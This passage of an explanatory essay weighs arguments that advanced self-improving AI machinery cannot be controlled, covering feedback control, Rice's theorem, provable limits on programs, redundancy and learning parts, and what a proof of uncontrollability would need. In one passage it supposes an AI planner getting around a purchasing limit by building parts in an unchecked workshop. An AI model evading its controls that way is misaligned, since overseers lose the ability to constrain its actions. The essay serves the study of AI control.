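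The limit on simulation is also less damaging than it sounds, because a controller can manage something it can't predict far ahead, as long as it keeps measuring. A thermostat, for example, copes with the weather without a forecast. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* contrasts a gas, whose pressure is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out, with three bodies orbiting one another, where tiny errors grow exponentially. Petillo suggests that control depends on which of these the world resembles more. But regular measurement can limit even errors that grow exponentially. An error that doubles every two days grows more than 30,000-fold in a month, but if the controller measures afresh every two days, the error never more than doubles.

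This fails when the harm appears too late to correct. If the solvent built up in people's bodies for twenty years before anyone fell ill, a controller that waited for illness would act twenty years too late. So delay and missing sensors are more serious limits than chaos.

### Rice's theorem

Landry also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. It implies that no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

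No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever order a spare part. Any program can be changed to order a part only if it reaches the end, by removing its ability to order parts and adding an instruction at the end to order one. A checker that worked on every changed program would therefore also show whether each original program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

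The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. Suppose every order from the centre has to pass through a small program with one rule:

**parts ordered = the smaller of (parts requested, 60 − parts already ordered this year)**

This program never orders more than 60 parts a year, whatever the planner requests, and an engineer can prove it in a few lines. Builders could also accept only programs that come with a proof of safety. This method would reject some safe programs, but it is consistent with Rice's theorem.

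*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) argues that advanced AI can't be fully controlled, but accepts that people can verify a simple, fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe. It focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can make such a system safer but never 100% safe.

A harder problem for the builders is that a proof about a program covers only what the proof describes. The rule above limits purchases but doesn't cover solvent in the river. To prove that the river stays clean, the builders would also need a correct description of the pipes, the soil and everything else that could carry the solvent, and the proof would hold only while that description stayed correct. The planner could also get around the purchasing rule by making parts in a workshop that the rule doesn't cover.

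### Margins, redundancy and systems that learn

A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* doubts that small errors must build up into failure. People already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, and an intelligent system could operate well within its limits and spend resources on backups, so that errors cancel out.

A simple model supports this. Suppose random changes raise or lower the centre's electricity use by about one megawatt a year, and the centre harms people if its use strays more than ten megawatts from the plan. With no correction, its use is almost certain to stray that far within 500 years. If the centre corrects half of any deviation each year, the chance falls below one in a hundred trillion. Even if selection also pushes its use up by one megawatt every year, the deviation settles at about two megawatts. A steady push of about five megawatts a year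 would be needed to bring the deviation to the ten-megawatt limit.

The model leaves out learning. Ellen accepts that backups work well in aircraft, but notes that an aircraft's code isn't constantly changing. If the centre's parts multiply by 10% a year, it has to remove more than about 9% of them a year to keep their number down. If it starts by removing 20% a year, but its method loses a twentieth of its effectiveness each year as the parts change, it will be removing too few after 16 years. The centre has to improve its checks at least as fast as its parts learn to pass them, and nobody knows whether it could keep this up indefinitely.

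Another reply to the commenter mentions Boeing, which had a panel come off one of its aircraft in flight in 2024, even though two earlier crashes had led to closer scrutiny. This shows that careful organizations overlook things, but not that failures become more frequent over time, which the argument depends on.

Ellen and Petillo also argue that adding intelligence to a system adds parts, and that interactions increase faster than the parts do. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs, and one of 1,000 parts has 499,500. Engineers usually restrict which parts can affect one another. If they divide the 1,000 parts into 100 groups of ten and connect each pair of groups through one guarded link, only 9,450 connections remain. But heat, vibration and chemicals also spread outside the planned connections, so this approach works better for software than for a factory.

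### What a proof would have to compare

None of this refutes the fifth step, but none of the limits establishes it either. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* calls the gap between necessary and possible control a difference in kind, but says proving it is "beyond the scope of this post". When a commenter asked for a link to the proof, Ellen didn't give one, replying that the reasoning uses an unfamiliar analytical language and that readers first need to understand the premises. *The Control Problem* also leaves out the formal reasoning to keep the essay short.

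Ellen says what someone would have to examine: how the machinery's parts must change, how those changes alter what the parts do, which of their effects selection can act on, and which effects a controller can detect and correct. A proof would have to express the last two as comparable quantities. It would then have to show that, for the same machinery over the same period, the minimum strength of selection's push toward effects that kill people exceeds the maximum strength with which any controller could push back.

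It would also have to do so for every design, because the claim covers "any system of any type", including self-sufficient machinery that its makers had kept small, slow to learn and easy to inspect. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a single working design would refute the claim that no possible design will work. But Yampolskiy also notes that nobody has published a proof that the control problem can be solved, and the examples of thermostats and aircraft are not such a proof.

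*The Control Problem* separates two conclusions a proof might reach. One is that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction stays below some acceptable level. The other is that extinction becomes certain in the long run. Limits on sensors, models and proofs support the first conclusion, and Ellen thinks it alone would be reason enough never to build such machinery. The second conclusion needs the comparison between selection and control, but the published versions of the argument don't include that comparison.
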